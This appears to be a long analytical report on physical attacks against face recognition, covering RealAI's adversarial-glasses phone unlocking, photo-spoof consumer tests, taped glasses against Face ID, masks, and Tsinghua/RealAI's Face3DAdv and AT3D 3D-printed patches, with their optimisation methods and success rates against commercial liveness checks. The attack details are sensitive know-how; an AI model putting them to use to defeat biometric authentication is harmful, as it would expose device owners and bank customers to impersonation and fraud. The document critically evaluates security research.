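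It is also unclear whether RealAI used GenAP, the face-generator method from the June paper. The timing fits, because a paper presented at a June conference would normally have been finished by January. The paper's attack also covers the same part of the face and requires no queries to the phone. But none of the four accounts mentions a generator or a forthcoming paper, and the "interference pattern" could also be one of the ordinary pixel patterns that the paper used for comparison. RealAI could also have combined several substitute models. Or it could have adjusted the pattern by testing it on one of the phones before the timed session, in which case the test was not a pure transfer attack.

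Later laboratory results make it even less certain that RealAI used GenAP on the phones. In the 2022 tests, a commercial liveness check passed only 5 per cent of the pictures of people in GenAP glasses. If RealAI did use GenAP, the phones' liveness detection must have been much less strict than that service, or absent.

### Government and finance apps

RealAI also reported getting past the face checks in apps. 兰 puts the number of apps at more than ten, in finance and government services, while Kang puts it at a dozen. Neither names the apps or says how many the team tried, so the success rate cannot be calculated.

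The most serious claim is Kang's report that the team impersonated the phone's owner and opened a bank account online. In 兰's later report, the researchers say only that someone *could* do this by combining the attack with an ID number and other personal information. The second version comes more directly from the team and is safer to rely on, but it is still unclear whether RealAI actually opened an account. Either way, the glasses would have defeated only the face check, and the attacker would have needed the owner's personal data for the rest.

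App checks also tend to require more from the user than a phone's lock screen does. The fraudsters in 兰's report prepared videos of faces nodding, shaking their heads, blinking and opening their mouths. A person wearing printed glasses can nod and open their mouth on request, but whether they can pass a blink check depends on whether the print leaves their eyes visible. None of the accounts describes any eye openings in the glasses or the actions that the apps requested.

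### Missing details and missing controls

None of the four accounts names the 19 phone models or gives their software versions and security settings. RealAI may have withheld the names to avoid helping thieves, which would be reasonable, but without them nobody else can repeat the test on the same phones or look up which sensors they used. If all 19 relied on the ordinary front camera, the demonstration tested only 2D face unlock and provides no evidence about depth sensing on Android. If even one of them measured depth, the result would be much more surprising.

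The accounts give no count of failed attempts either. An average of 47 seconds per phone leaves time for several tries, so "unlocked" could mean on the first try or the fifth. If each try had an independent 50 per cent chance of working and the tester allowed up to five per phone, a phone would open 97 per cent of the time, and all 19 would open in about 55 per cent of such sessions. Unlocking every phone is therefore compatible with a success rate of only 50 per cent per attempt. Independence is an optimistic assumption for repeated tries by the same person, but it is more plausible when the pattern brings the face close to the matching threshold and a slight turn of the head decides the outcome.

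Controls would have shown what opened the phones. The most basic is the wearer's bare face, since some phones might have opened without any glasses if the wearer resembled the owner. Plain glasses, or a blank strip in the same place, would have tested whether the phones relied much on the eye region. Some systems might tolerate a covered region by giving more weight to the rest of the face.

Testing an unaltered print of the owner's eyes would have been more informative. Pasted eyes did well enough against Face++ in the June paper to be a serious rival explanation. If they had opened all 19 phones, the demonstration would still have exposed a severe weakness, but adversarial examples would have had little to do with it. If an ordinary printed photograph of the owner had opened them, the main fault would have been in liveness detection. BestHub's Java Architect Essentials summary contrasts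 the glasses with the older method of holding up a photograph but does not report that anyone tried that method on these phones.

The iPhone 11 was at best a comparison, rather than the control described in that summary, because it differed from the other phones in maker, recognition model and threshold as well as sensors. Depth sensing is the most likely reason it stayed locked, but the evidence comes from only one phone. If one of the 20 phones was going to stay locked for some unrelated reason, there was a 1 in 20 chance that it would be the iPhone.

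### How much 19 out of 19 can show

Suppose that every Android phone of the kind tested opens with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of 19 successes in a row is then p¹⁹. The 95 per cent lower bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p¹⁹ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/19) ≈ 0.854

If the true success rate were below about 85 per cent, a perfect score would occur in fewer than one in 20 such tests. Even on these favourable assumptions, the glasses might have failed to unlock about one phone in seven.

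But the phones were not independent samples. RealAI selected them, and none of the accounts explains how, beyond noting the range of brands and prices. More importantly, several may have run the same or very similar recognition software. Zhang Xudong, a senior product manager at RealAI, told 兰 that the industry mainly used a few fixed methods that were very similar. Phone makers can also buy the software from outside suppliers such as Megvii, whose *Device Authentication Solution* offers face authentication for smartphones. None of the accounts links Megvii to the tested phones, however.

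In the extreme case, phones with the same software would always give the same result, so the sample size would be the number of different systems, k, and the lower bound would be 0.05^(1/k).

| Different systems among the 19 phones | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 19 | 85% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 1 | 5% |

The row for five systems would apply if each brand used its own single system in all its phones. But two phones with the same software can differ in their cameras and thresholds, so testing a second one adds some information, though less than testing an independent phone would. A bound between 55 and 85 per cent seems reasonable if the brands did not share suppliers, and a lower one if they did.

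These figures estimate only how many phones would open for this wearer in glasses made to imitate this owner. Most phone owners would want to know whether a thief could do the same to them, and for that question the sample is one wearer and one owner, however many phones were tested.

If each phone had independently had a 35 per cent chance of opening, the rate in the June paper, all 19 would have opened about twice in a billion tests. If all the phones had instead run one system that a pattern could fool for 35 per cent of pairs, all 19 would have opened for 35 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. RealAI's result therefore strongly suggests either that the phones responded very much alike or that they, or this pair, were far easier to fool than the service and pairs in the paper, but it doesn't show which.

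The choice of pair could also have affected the result. With a 35 per cent success rate, a team that tried five pairs in advance would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked. The accounts do not indicate that RealAI did this, but they do not explain how it chose the wearer and the owner. The person enrolled can make a difference. IOActive's *Biometric Hacking* (2022), which describes a later set of phone tests, reports bypassing every device for "at least one" of the participants, a weaker result than bypassing every device for all of them.

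Testing one phone with ten wearers, each impersonating a different owner, would have revealed more about the risk to an ordinary user than testing another 19 phones with the same two people. Android's requirement that a spoof acceptance rate be measured on at least ten enrolled faces reflects this. RealAI's test, as reported, used one face and an unknown number of attempts, so no one can calculate such a rate from it.

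If RealAI's description is accurate, at least one person could unlock phones from five major brands, across the whole price range, while wearing a piece of printed paper. The statistics limit claims about how common this weakness was, but they don't cast doubt on its existence. Even a single success on a single model would give a manufacturer reason to investigate.

### RealAI's warnings and its products

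RealAI's main warning, according to Kang, was that although the core algorithm was difficult to develop, the attack would become much easier if a hacker made it public. Zhang gave the same warning two months later and argued that criminals could use one such tool against many apps because recognition systems were similar.

A public tool would remove the hardest part of the work. To unlock a phone, though, a thief would still need the device, a suitable photograph of its owner and a pattern computed for the thief's face and the owner's. Apps are more exposed because the attacker can use their own phone.

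Criminals already had a simpler way to get past face recognition in apps. The fraud case in 兰's report involved invoices for more than 500 million yuan, issued through shell companies. To register the companies, members of the group animated portraits they had bought and fed the videos to the apps through modified phones whose cameras never switched on. The suspects said they charged between 25 and 300 yuan per job, and an online seller offered 兰 a modified phone for 1,650 yuan. This digital attack required no printing and no computed pattern. Zhang acknowledged that most face recognition fraud at the time used fakes to get past liveness detection, and described adversarial examples as a gradually emerging threat.

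In January, RealAI's researchers suggested that face recognition apps add a module to check for adversarial examples. In March, Zhang called for urgent upgrades, starting with platforms that have many users, handle confidential information or affect the public interest. He wanted apps to detect and block phone emulators (programs that imitate a phone on a computer) and more phone makers to support 3D face recognition.

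RealAI had a commercial interest in some of this because it sells AI security. A striking demonstration of insecurity advertises its business, and a detection module is a product it could supply. *基于第三代人工智能的DeepReal深度伪造内容检测平台推出* (马, 2021) reports that in July 2021, less than six months after the announcement, RealAI launched DeepReal, a platform for detecting deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered images, video and audio of people. Xiao Zihao of RealAI later told Xinmin Weekly (2023) that the company's techniques could intercept deepfake attacks in the identity checks of some financial institutions, and that common detection methods reached 99.9 per cent accuracy on public datasets. *China's RealAI Launches World's First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool* (Sun, 2024) covers another product, RealBelieve, which checks video streams and web content as the user views them.

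These products would not necessarily stop the glasses. Xiao described two detection methods, which look for traces of image editing and for unnatural behaviour, such as going a long time without blinking. A camera pointed at a person in printed glasses records a real scene, so there are no editing traces. The second method might work if the print covers the eyes.

The connection with Tsinghua was not an independent check on the demonstration. Zhang Bo, who headed the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was also RealAI's chief scientist, according to 马. Headlines that credited the phone test to Tsinghua researchers may have made it sound more like a peer-reviewed experiment than a company announcement.

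The recommendation for 3D face recognition has the best support of all the recommendations and the least obvious benefit to RealAI, because phone makers would have to get the sensors from hardware suppliers. The demonstration's only evidence for it is a single iPhone, but the physical reasoning is sound, since flat printed glasses hardly change the measured shape of a face. Later attackers therefore turned to shaped objects. *Face De-Identification* describes physical tests in which 3D adversarial meshes evaded two mobile systems, two access-control systems and four commercial anti-spoofing services.

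## Photographs, masks and taped glasses against phones, 2019 to 2026

RealAI may not have needed a computed pattern to unlock the 19 phones in its January 2021 demonstration. No account of the demonstration mentions a trial with an ordinary photograph of the owner. Between 2019 and 2026, consumer organisations and a security company tested several hundred other phones by holding photographs up to them, and a large share of the phones unlocked.

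### Consumer tests with a photograph

In January 2019 the Consumentenbond, a Dutch consumer association, reported that it had tested 110 phones with face unlock and opened 42 of them with a photograph of the owner. According to the press release quoted by the Dutch IT news site Computable, the phones that failed included Samsung's Galaxy A7 and A8, three Huawei P20 models, two Nokia phones and two Sony phones.

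The association said little about its method. WeLiveSecurity (2019) mentions a "good portrait photo", while Sophos News' *A photo will unlock many Android phones using facial recognition* (2019) suggests that almost any picture would do, even a selfie or an image from social media. The difference matters because a thief can easily copy a picture from a social network but may struggle to get a sharp frontal portrait.

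Most of the phones that failed were cheap, but price did not reliably predict the result. TechSpot's *Photos unlock 40% of Android phones with face recognition* lists Huawei's P20 series as failing and its Mate 20 series as passing. All the iPhones and OnePlus phones passed. Three LG models and the Honor 7A resisted the photograph on their strict security setting but opened on a looser one. A phone's settings could therefore change the result, and none of the accounts of RealAI's test gives the settings used.

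The British organisation Which? reports in *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo* that its laboratory had tested 48 new phones since August 2022 and unlocked 19 of them with printed photos. The pictures were not particularly sharp, and the testers used a standard office printer and plain paper. The phones that failed ranged in price from about £90 to £950. Axworthy's *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo* reports that HMD Global, the company behind Nokia phones, told Which? that its own tests with printed pictures had found no problem. Two laboratories can evidently get different results from the same models, perhaps because of the print or the light.

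Both organisations later published larger totals. Speight reports 133 failures among the 208 phones Which? had tested since October 2022. NL Times' *Dutch watchdog finds most smartphones can be unlocked with just a picture* (2026) reports 92 failures among the 133 phones that the Consumentenbond had tested since June 2023 and that were still on sale.

| Tester and period | Phones tested | Opened with a photograph | Share |
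|---|---|---|---|
| Consumentenbond, published January 2019 | 110 | 42 | 38% |
| Which?, from August 2022, published 2023 | 48 | 19 | 40% |
| Which?, from October 2022, reported April 2026 | 208 | 133 | 64% |
| Consumentenbond, from June 2023, published July 2026 | 133 | 92 | 69% |

The two Which? rows overlap. The Consumentenbond ran its 2019 test with international partners, so it and Which? may also share some laboratory results. Their agreement is therefore not fully independent confirmation. The OECD's *Android Facial Recognition Flaw Allows Unauthorized Access via Photos* (2026) treats the 64 per cent as a share of Android phones, but Speight refers only to phones. If the 208 phones include iPhones, the failure rate among Android phones alone is higher.

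The Which? failure rate rose from 53 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2024, then fell to 63 per cent in 2025. The Consumentenbond's figure three years before its latest one was 43 per cent. These rates alone do not show that phones got worse, because each organisation chooses which models to test, and a year with more cheap phones would push the rate up even if no manufacturer had changed anything. The results for individual brands are more informative. In 2019 every OnePlus phone passed, and so did Motorola's 2018 models. In the 2026 Dutch results, Motorola had more failures than any other brand, with 19 models, and the 750-euro OnePlus 15 also failed.

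A phone with an ordinary camera can still pass the Which? test. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 passed, although they have no depth sensor for face unlock. Samsung's Galaxy S25 range failed, but the S26 range passed. Liveness software can therefore determine whether a phone accepts a printed photo.

Apple's first folding phone, the iPhone Duo, went on sale without the Face ID sensors. In November 2026, a test version of the operating system added face unlock through the ordinary camera. Simons (2026), in *Apple brings camera-based Face ID to iPhone Duo*, notes that owners cannot use it for purchases or passwords. AppleInsider's *Apple's face unlock for iPhone Duo works well, avoids Android's issues* (2026) says that a photograph can't trick it. Three days later, the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), in *博主实测翻车*, reported that a blogger had published a video of a photograph tricking it.

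This evidence is weak because it comes from one unnamed blogger testing unfinished software. If other testers confirm that a photograph can unlock an Apple phone that lacks the depth sensor, that would suggest the sensor is the main protection and help explain why RealAI's glasses did not unlock the iPhone 11.

### IOActive's five phones

A count of failed phones doesn't show how hard each one was to fool. Gonzalez and Moles (2022), in *Facial Recognition Research*, examined five phones more closely for the security company IOActive: a Samsung Galaxy S10+, a OnePlus 7 Pro, a Vivo V15 Pro, a Xiaomi Mi 9 and a Nokia 9 PureView. All ran Android 10 and used a single front camera for face unlock. Three came from Chinese brands, so they were probably similar to at least some of the phones in RealAI's test.

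Three men and two women enrolled their faces. The testers photographed them from the front, in the same light and at about the same distance as during enrolment, and retouched the pictures to make the skin look natural and the face less flat. They showed each picture to the phone on a screen, and had a cut-out print with a lamp and a changeable background for cases where the screen didn't work.

Gonzalez and Moles measured the spoof acceptance rate with five enrolled faces and normally made 20 attempts on each. That makes 100 attempts per phone, which matches Android's minimum but with half as many people. The number of people matters if some faces are much easier to copy than others.

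Gonzalez and Moles recorded whether the picture opened each phone reliably, occasionally or never for each of five volunteers. Every phone opened for at least one of them. They saw a weak sign that success varied with ethnicity and suggest that the camera's handling of contrast or an unbalanced set of training photographs might explain it, but five people are too few to establish a link.

The OnePlus 7 Pro result shows that passing a consumer test can mean little. Every OnePlus phone in the Dutch test of 2019 resisted the photograph, but IOActive's more careful testers unlocked this later model. Their volunteers had posed for the picture, however, and a thief relying on a holiday snapshot would probably do worse.

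Gonzalez and Moles then studied the OnePlus phone's face unlock software. The app first checks that the image contains a whole face, bright and sharp enough, facing forward and with open eyes. It computes a liveness score, extracts the facial features and sends them to a protected part of the phone's hardware, which compares them with the enrolled ones. The phone unlocks if the features match and a number called "hackerValue" is below 0.95.

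If that number runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for more suspicious faces, as its name suggests, the limit is loose enough to admit a face that scored 0.9. A check for open eyes also does not stop a portrait of somebody with open eyes, or a printed strip with eyes on it.

The app had another weakness that matters more for computed patterns, because it wrote useful values to the phone's internal log while it evaluated a face. Gonzalez and Moles planned to use these values to improve their attacks but, according to IOActive's summary, did not use them for the published results. A thief can't normally read the log of a locked phone, but a laboratory could read the values from its own phone and use them to adjust a pair of glasses step by step. The researchers with infrared lamps had worked in a similar way in 2018, by watching the distance on a screen.

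### Taped glasses and a sleeping owner

A photograph has no depth, so Face ID rejects it. In 2019, Chen and colleagues at Tencent found a weakness in its check that the owner's eyes are open and looking at the phone. Without this check, anyone could unlock a sleeping owner's phone by pointing it at the owner's face.

Apple wanted Face ID to work for people in sunglasses, but the lenses reduce the light that reaches the eyes and returns to the sensor. The Tencent researchers used an infrared camera to see what remained visible of an eye in this reduced light. They found a dark area with a bright spot that moved with the person's gaze and was in the middle when the person looked straight ahead. They also found that once Face ID detected glasses, it took no 3D information from the area around the eyes.

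This left the system only a very simple flat image to check. The researchers put black and white tape on ordinary glasses to imitate the dark area and the spot, and called them X-glasses. One pair could work on different people because the tape did not represent anyone in particular.

The trick needed the phone's real owner, because the tape got past only the check for open eyes. Face ID still measured the nose, cheeks and jaw and compared them with the enrolled face. In the demonstration, the researchers unlocked the phone of someone playing the sleeping victim and then transferred money through a payment app. They did not report how many attempts they made or how many phones they tested. They recommended that Face ID use texture and depth to decide whether the eyes are real.

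Face ID might not reject printed glasses for being flat, because it seems to have skipped depth measurements in the region that such glasses cover. But the rest of the attacker's face would still have the wrong shape. Taped glasses avoid this problem because the attacker puts them on the phone's owner, who is asleep.

### Kneron's masks

Unlike a photograph, a mask can reproduce the three-dimensional shape of a face. In December 2019 the San Diego company Kneron announced that it had used high-quality 3D masks to make purchases at Alipay and WeChat payment terminals in shops in Asia. *Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos* (Roberts, 2019) explains that the terminals already held an image of the person whose face the mask copied. The operators did not respond to Roberts's questions.

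Kneron reported that a photograph on a phone screen fooled a self-boarding terminal at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport and the systems that let passengers pay with their faces at railway stations in China. The company could not fool the iPhone X.

Kneron reported these results itself. It was developing its own face recognition, and its chief executive used the occasion to criticise competitors for taking shortcuts. Roberts gives no count of attempts, failures or people. He also doesn't report whether Kneron tried a flat photograph at the payment terminals, so the test doesn't show that the expensive masks were necessary there.

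Kneron itself thought widespread fraud unlikely, because the masks came from specialist makers in Japan. It saw more danger for famous or wealthy people, who would justify the expense. Chen and colleagues similarly note that the mask the Vietnamese company Bkav used to beat Face ID in 2017 required 3D information about the victim, and that others found the result difficult to replicate. IOActive, however, built its masks from 3D models computed from flat pictures, so an attacker doesn't need to scan the victim's head to fool an ordinary camera.

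### Cost, skill and access

All of these attacks except the mask use cheap materials. A photograph takes one sheet of office paper, and Sharif's team printed its 2016 glasses for about 22 cents. The attacks differ more in what the attacker has to know and whom the attacker has to reach.

| Object | What the attacker needs | Source of the owner's identity | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | A picture of the owner | The pictured face | Liveness detection |
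| 3D mask | Pictures or a scan of the owner, and a mask maker | The copied face | Liveness detection, plus accuracy of shape if the phone measures depth |
| Taped glasses | The owner, asleep | The owner's own face | Getting near the owner |
| Adversarial glasses | Pictures of owner and wearer, a substitute model, programming skill | The pattern together with the wearer's face | Matching, and any liveness check that reacts to the print |

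Cao and colleagues studied the value of easy access directly. They noted that researchers usually prize attacks that people can't see, even though nobody is there to notice an attack at an unattended door or terminal. They surveyed people who work in the industry, who regarded simple, visible attacks as a greater threat to commercial systems than sophisticated, invisible ones. Three of the study's seven researchers work at Ping An Technology, a Chinese company, so the team itself had some contact with commercial practice.

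The team tested a simple attack called AdvColor, which changes the colour of the light falling on a printed portrait. It chooses only three numbers, the strengths of red, green and blue, compared with the thousands of pixel values in a pair of glasses. It searches for them with particle swarm optimisation, as Sharif's team did against Face++, but the liveness model returns only "live" or "spoof". The search averages over simulated changes in brightness, angle and position, and penalises colours that would make the picture fail the quality check.

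The attack targeted CDCN++, a well-known liveness model, and separate models for image quality and matching. Only 7 per cent of the printed portraits passed the liveness check under ordinary light, but more than 96 per cent passed under the computed light. With the computed light, 88 per cent of the attacks succeeded against the whole pipeline. The lamp and a tripod cost less than 38 dollars.

The attack is slightly harder than its price suggests. In simulation, the basic version needed an average of only 34 queries to fool the liveness model, but the version that could handle changing conditions needed 24,315, far more than a locked phone allows. However, Cao and colleagues found some colours that worked on many portraits, so a later attacker could reuse them without repeating the search. Adversarial glasses can't be reused this way, because each pair has to suit one wearer and one phone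 owner.

The experiment also did not involve unlocking a phone. The researchers photographed the lit portraits with an iPhone 13 and gave the pictures to models on a computer. It is an open question whether the same colours would fool a phone's own liveness detection. A computed colour may be as specific to one liveness model as a computed glasses pattern is to one recognition model.

AdvColor has features of both a simple presentation attack and an adversarial example, because it uses computation to get past liveness detection rather than face matching. Printed glasses use computation to fool the matching and rely on the wearer's living face to pass the liveness check, so they work better than a flat, still photograph when an app asks the user to nod.

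In practice the advantage may be small. The GenAP glasses passed the 2022 liveness check 5 per cent of the time, less than the 7 per cent that Cao and colleagues recorded for plain printed portraits. The two figures come from different liveness systems and are not directly comparable, but they don't support the idea that a live face around the print is enough to pass.

A thief with a stolen phone would therefore have good reason to try a photograph of the owner first, because this requires no programming and no picture of the thief. Printed glasses would make sense only for phones that the photograph failed to unlock, and on those phones the print might trigger the liveness check.

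### What a photograph might have done to RealAI's phones

Many phones of the period could be unlocked without an adversarial pattern. This also helps explain RealAI's result. If a phone accepts an entire face on flat paper, its liveness detection is unlikely to reject a living person because of a paper strip across the eyes. The 5 per cent pass rate in the 2022 check would then be weak evidence of how well the glasses worked on cheap phones in 2021.

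It does not follow that an ordinary photograph would have opened all 19. At the 2019 Dutch failure rate of 38 per cent, the expected number is about seven. Some of the phones may have shared software, but even if they ran only five different systems, each with an independent 38 per cent chance of accepting a photograph, all five would do so less than 1 per cent of the time:

0.38⁵ ≈ 0.008

At the 2026 rate of 69 per cent, the chance is about 16 per cent. The earlier rate is closer in date to RealAI's test, which included flagship phones, and flagships had done better than cheap models in 2019. On this evidence, a casual photograph would probably have failed to unlock some of the 19 phones.

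With careful photographs, IOActive opened all five phones it tested, though only for some of the volunteers. RealAI's test, as reported, involved a single enrolled face. If that face was easy to copy, a good retouched portrait might have matched the glasses' perfect score. The two estimates differ because of the quality of the picture and the choice of person.

Photograph tests also provide very little information about matching, because a portrait shows the owner's own features. Weak liveness detection can't explain why the phones accepted RealAI's wearer as the owner, because the wearer had a different nose, mouth and jaw. The remaining possible explanations are the computed pattern, the printed eyes alone and a natural resemblance between wearer and owner.

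Two of IOActive's procedures could have helped to separate these explanations. Its testers covered parts of real faces, photographs and masks with cloth or paper to find out how much of a face a phone needed to unlock. They also had pairs of similar-looking people try to open each other's phones. Gonzalez and Moles describe both procedures but publish results only for the flat pictures. On RealAI's 19 phones, the lookalike test would have supplied the missing trial with the wearer's bare face. Covering everything except the owner's eyes would have shown whether any of the phones unlocked from the eyes alone.

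## Three-dimensional patches and attacks on liveness detection, from 2022

Liveness detection is the main obstacle for flat printed glasses. The commercial check that rejected nearly all the pictures of GenAP glasses in 2022 used only ordinary photographs. A device that also measures depth or takes infrared pictures has more information to use. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, a 2023 paper from Tsinghua, Peking University and RealAI, compares how flat and shaped objects appear to each type of sensor.

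In a depth map, a strip of paper appears as a smooth surface with a sharp edge where the eye sockets and the bridge of the nose should be. In an infrared picture, the printed eyes may fade because the inks lose contrast. A detector can flag either fault without being designed to recognize adversarial patterns. An attacker could print the pattern in ink that absorbs infrared, but the paper would still lack the shape of a nose. The Tsinghua group and RealAI therefore began to model the face in three dimensions, at first to compute a better pattern and later to print the shape as well.

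### Rebuilding a face from one photograph

In 2022, Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua and RealAI introduced the method Face3DAdv and the simulator it depends on. They wanted a repeatable test, because results from a few volunteers vary with the printer, the room and the people.

The simulator needs a single photograph x. A generator G, built on StyleGAN, turns a list of numbers w into a 3D face. The face has a shape s and a texture t, which is the coloured image that covers the shape. A renderer R then draws what a camera would see from viewpoint V in light L. To find the list that reproduces the photograph, the program solves

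minimise over w:  ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖² + λ · ‖x′ − x‖₁,  where x′ = R(G(w); V₀, L₀)

V₀ and L₀ stand for a neutral view and neutral light. The first term keeps the embedding of the rebuilt face close to that of the real one, and the second keeps the colours close pixel by pixel. A single frontal photograph shows little about how far the nose sticks out, so the generator infers a plausible shape from the faces it has learned from.

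The program can then paint a patch into the texture and render the face from any angle. The standard test uses 188 pictures of each of 200 faces. Thirty show the head tilted up or down by up to 15 degrees, 30 show it turned sideways by up to 15 degrees, 20 vary the direction of the light, and 108 combine all three changes. Each attack is therefore tested on 37,600 pictures, far more than volunteers could pose for.

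### Glasses computed for a moving head

Face3DAdv uses the simulator to compute patterns as well as to test them. It applies expectation over transformation, but earlier programs mostly imitated a turn of the head by rotating or stretching a flat picture. Here the program turns the modelled head itself, so the pattern bends over the nose and narrows towards the far side as a real print would. With s for the attacker's own face shape, the problem is

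minimise over t:  E ‖f(R(s, t; V, L)) − f(x_owner)‖²,  with V and L drawn from the simulated angles and lights

The texture can differ from the attacker's only inside the glasses mask. The shape stays fixed, because changing it only inside the mask would gradually make that part stop fitting the rest of the face.

Yang and colleagues also changed how the program draws its viewing conditions. An ordinary random draw wastes effort on views in which the pattern already works, so they made difficult views more likely:

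P(V, L) = e^J(V, L) / Σ e^J

J is the remaining distance between the two embeddings in a given view, and the sum runs over all candidate views. If three views have remaining distances of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, the program picks them with probabilities of 21, 32 and 47 per cent. In practice, it considers 20 candidates in each round and draws ten.

This refinement, called importance sampling, changed the success rate by only −0.2 to +2.3 percentage points across three recognition models and three kinds of variation. The 3D model helped more, and the face generator helped most. The table shows impersonation rates on two unseen models when angle and light vary together, for glasses computed on ArcFace and faces from CelebA-HQ. All the results are simulated.

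| Pattern | Conditions simulated during computation | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free pixels | Changes to a flat picture | 6% | 13% |
| Free pixels | 3D head and light | 9% | 19% |
| Generated face (GenAP) | No 3D head | 19% | 35% |
| Generated face | 3D head and light | 24% | 42% |

Restricting the pattern to generated faces added 13 to 24 points, and simulating the head in 3D added 3 to 7.

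Yang and colleagues also tested the hat sticker from *AdvHat* for impersonation, whereas *AdvHat* had tested it only for dodging. Computed on CosFace, the sticker fooled ArcFace and FaceNet in 2 to 5 per cent of the simulated pictures. Face3DAdv raised the rate to between 9 and 12 per cent, so a hat remains a poor way to impersonate someone. In another simulated test, patterned respirator masks fooled a recognition model that uses a depth image as well as a colour one. The masks changed only the colours, which suggests that adding depth to the matching stage does not by itself protect it.

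### How well the simulator predicted real glasses

Yang and colleagues then tested real glasses on five volunteers, who all impersonated the same person from Labeled Faces in the Wild. They report success rates against CosFace but don't state which model they computed the glasses on, so the table gives simulated averages for two possible models, both using the version with the face generator.

| Condition | Simulated, computed on ArcFace | Simulated, computed on CosFace | Real glasses |
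|---|---|---|---|
| Head tilted up or down | 32% | 87% | 65% |
| Head turned sideways | 42% | 98% | 69% |
| Changing light | 47% | 99% | 72% |

The simulated results were too optimistic by 23 to 29 points if the team used CosFace, which seems more likely, and too pessimistic by about as much if it used ArcFace. In either case, the single target could account for part of the gap, because the simulated figures are averages over many pairs.

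The simulator ranked the conditions and the attacks correctly. Tilting the head reduced the attack's success most, changing the light reduced it least, and Face3DAdv beat GenAP in all three conditions by 15 to 22 points. The simulator is therefore useful for comparing two attacks or two recognition models, but its percentages do not predict how well a printed object will work.

The largest difference was in liveness detection. The commercial check passed 85.5 per cent of the pictures of people in Face3DAdv glasses, compared with 5.1 per cent for GenAP. The cause is probably the shape of the glasses rather than their pattern. The team 3D-printed the new glasses and pasted them to the volunteers' faces, and it describes the older method as two-dimensional. Yang and colleagues attribute the result to the glasses leaving the depth of the face almost unchanged. But the service received pictures,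 not depth measurements, so it must have relied on visible signs of flatness, such as raised edges and misplaced shadows. Testing the GenAP pattern on the shaped glasses would have made the cause clearer. *Face3DAdv* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a journal version of the work.

### A printed piece of another face

Face3DAdv keeps the shape of the attacker's face and changes only the colours. A 2023 paper introduced AT3D (adversarial textured 3D meshes), which changes both shape and colour. The attacker wears the resulting coloured piece of a face over the eyes, the eyes and nose, or the mouth and chin.

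A mesh describes a surface as points, called vertices, joined into triangles. The mesh for the eyes and nose has 35,709 vertices, each with three coordinates and three colour values, for a total of 214,254 numbers. When the researchers first adjusted all of these freely, the surface developed spikes and folded through itself, and the search often got stuck.

They then switched to a 3D morphable model, a statistical description of how human faces vary. It builds any face by adding weighted differences to an average:

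shape = average shape + B_id · α + B_exp · β

texture = average texture + B_tex · τ

The matrices B hold typical differences in identity, expression and colouring, which the model learned from scanned faces. The attacker can change only 224 weights (80 in α, 64 in β and 80 in τ) instead of more than 200,000 numbers, and every combination still looks roughly like a face. GenAP had used the same idea in two dimensions.

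The computation goes as follows:

1. A network estimates the weights for the attacker and for the target from one photograph of each.
2. The program starts from the target's shape and colouring but gives them the attacker's pose, so that the piece will fit.
3. It keeps only the triangles in the chosen region, renders them and lays them over the attacker's photograph.
4. It calculates how each weight affects the cosine similarity to the target, working back through the recognition model and the renderer, and adjusts α, β and τ in turn.

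After 300 rounds the mesh is ready for a 3D printer.

The next table shows how often the finished patterns fooled one commercial recognition service when they existed only as image files. The researchers computed the patterns on ArcFace for 400 pairs from CelebA-HQ and identified the service only by a code.

| Region | Flat, momentum attack | Flat, averaged over conditions | Mesh, free vertices | Mesh, face-model weights |
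|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 4% | 16% | 28% | 54% |
| Eyes and nose | 11% | 36% | 75% | 87% |
| Mouth and chin | 2% | 9% | 32% | 50% |

The researchers attribute the last column's advantage to less overfitting, but this can be only part of the explanation. For the eye region, the free-vertex search fooled its own substitute model, ArcFace, for only 63 per cent of pairs, compared with 97 per cent for the face-model version. The search was therefore failing to find good solutions, as well as finding ones that transferred badly to other models. With another substitute model, flat patterns over the eyes and nose did better than the mesh, fooling CosFace for 95 per cent of pairs compared with 88 per cent.

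The finished eye-and-nose pieces fooled the commercial service for 85 per cent of pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild when the search began with the target's shape and colours, and for 42 per cent when it began with the attacker's. Much of their effect therefore seems to come from real features of the target, as it does with a mask.

As with the pasted eyes in 2021, it is hard to tell how much of AT3D's success comes from adversarial computation and how much from being part of a good mask. This is because the researchers do not report testing the target's eyes and nose printed in 3D without any further computation, and they left GenAP, their group's best flat method for transfer, out of the comparison.

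### Fifty pairs, two phones and two access-control systems

For the physical tests, the researchers photographed volunteers, computed an eye-and-nose piece for each of 50 pairs of attacker and victim, printed the pieces and pasted them to the attackers' faces. They tested three recognition services (from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent), four anti-spoofing services (FaceID, SenseID, Tencent's and Aliyun's), two phones and two access-control systems. FaceID is a Face++ product unrelated to Apple's Face ID. To protect the companies, the researchers randomly assigned codes to the services and did not name the devices' makers.

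| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognition service 1 | Average similarity 82, up from 22 |
| Recognition service 2 | Average similarity 84, up from 9 |
| Recognition service 3 | Average similarity 75, up from 24 |
| Anti-spoofing service 1 | 46 of 50 passed |
| Anti-spoofing service 2 | 48 of 50 passed |
| Anti-spoofing service 3 | 41 of 50 passed |
| Anti-spoofing service 4 | 48 of 50 passed |
| Device S-1 | 23 of 50 pairs accepted |
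| Device S-2 | 6 of 10 pairs accepted |
| Device S-3 | 7 of 10 pairs accepted |
| Device S-4 | 3 of 10 pairs accepted |

The recognition services returned scores out of 100. The researchers give averages without thresholds, so the number of successful impersonations is unknown. The scores without the printed piece rule out natural resemblance as the main cause.

The results from the devices are the most informative because the devices checked both whether the face matched and whether it was live. On S-1, 33 of the 50 pairs scored above the default threshold of 70. The liveness check stopped 10 of those 33 (30 per cent), leaving 23, whereas the online anti-spoofing services had stopped between 4 and 18 per cent. One likely reason is that the device had more sensors, while the services received only a picture.

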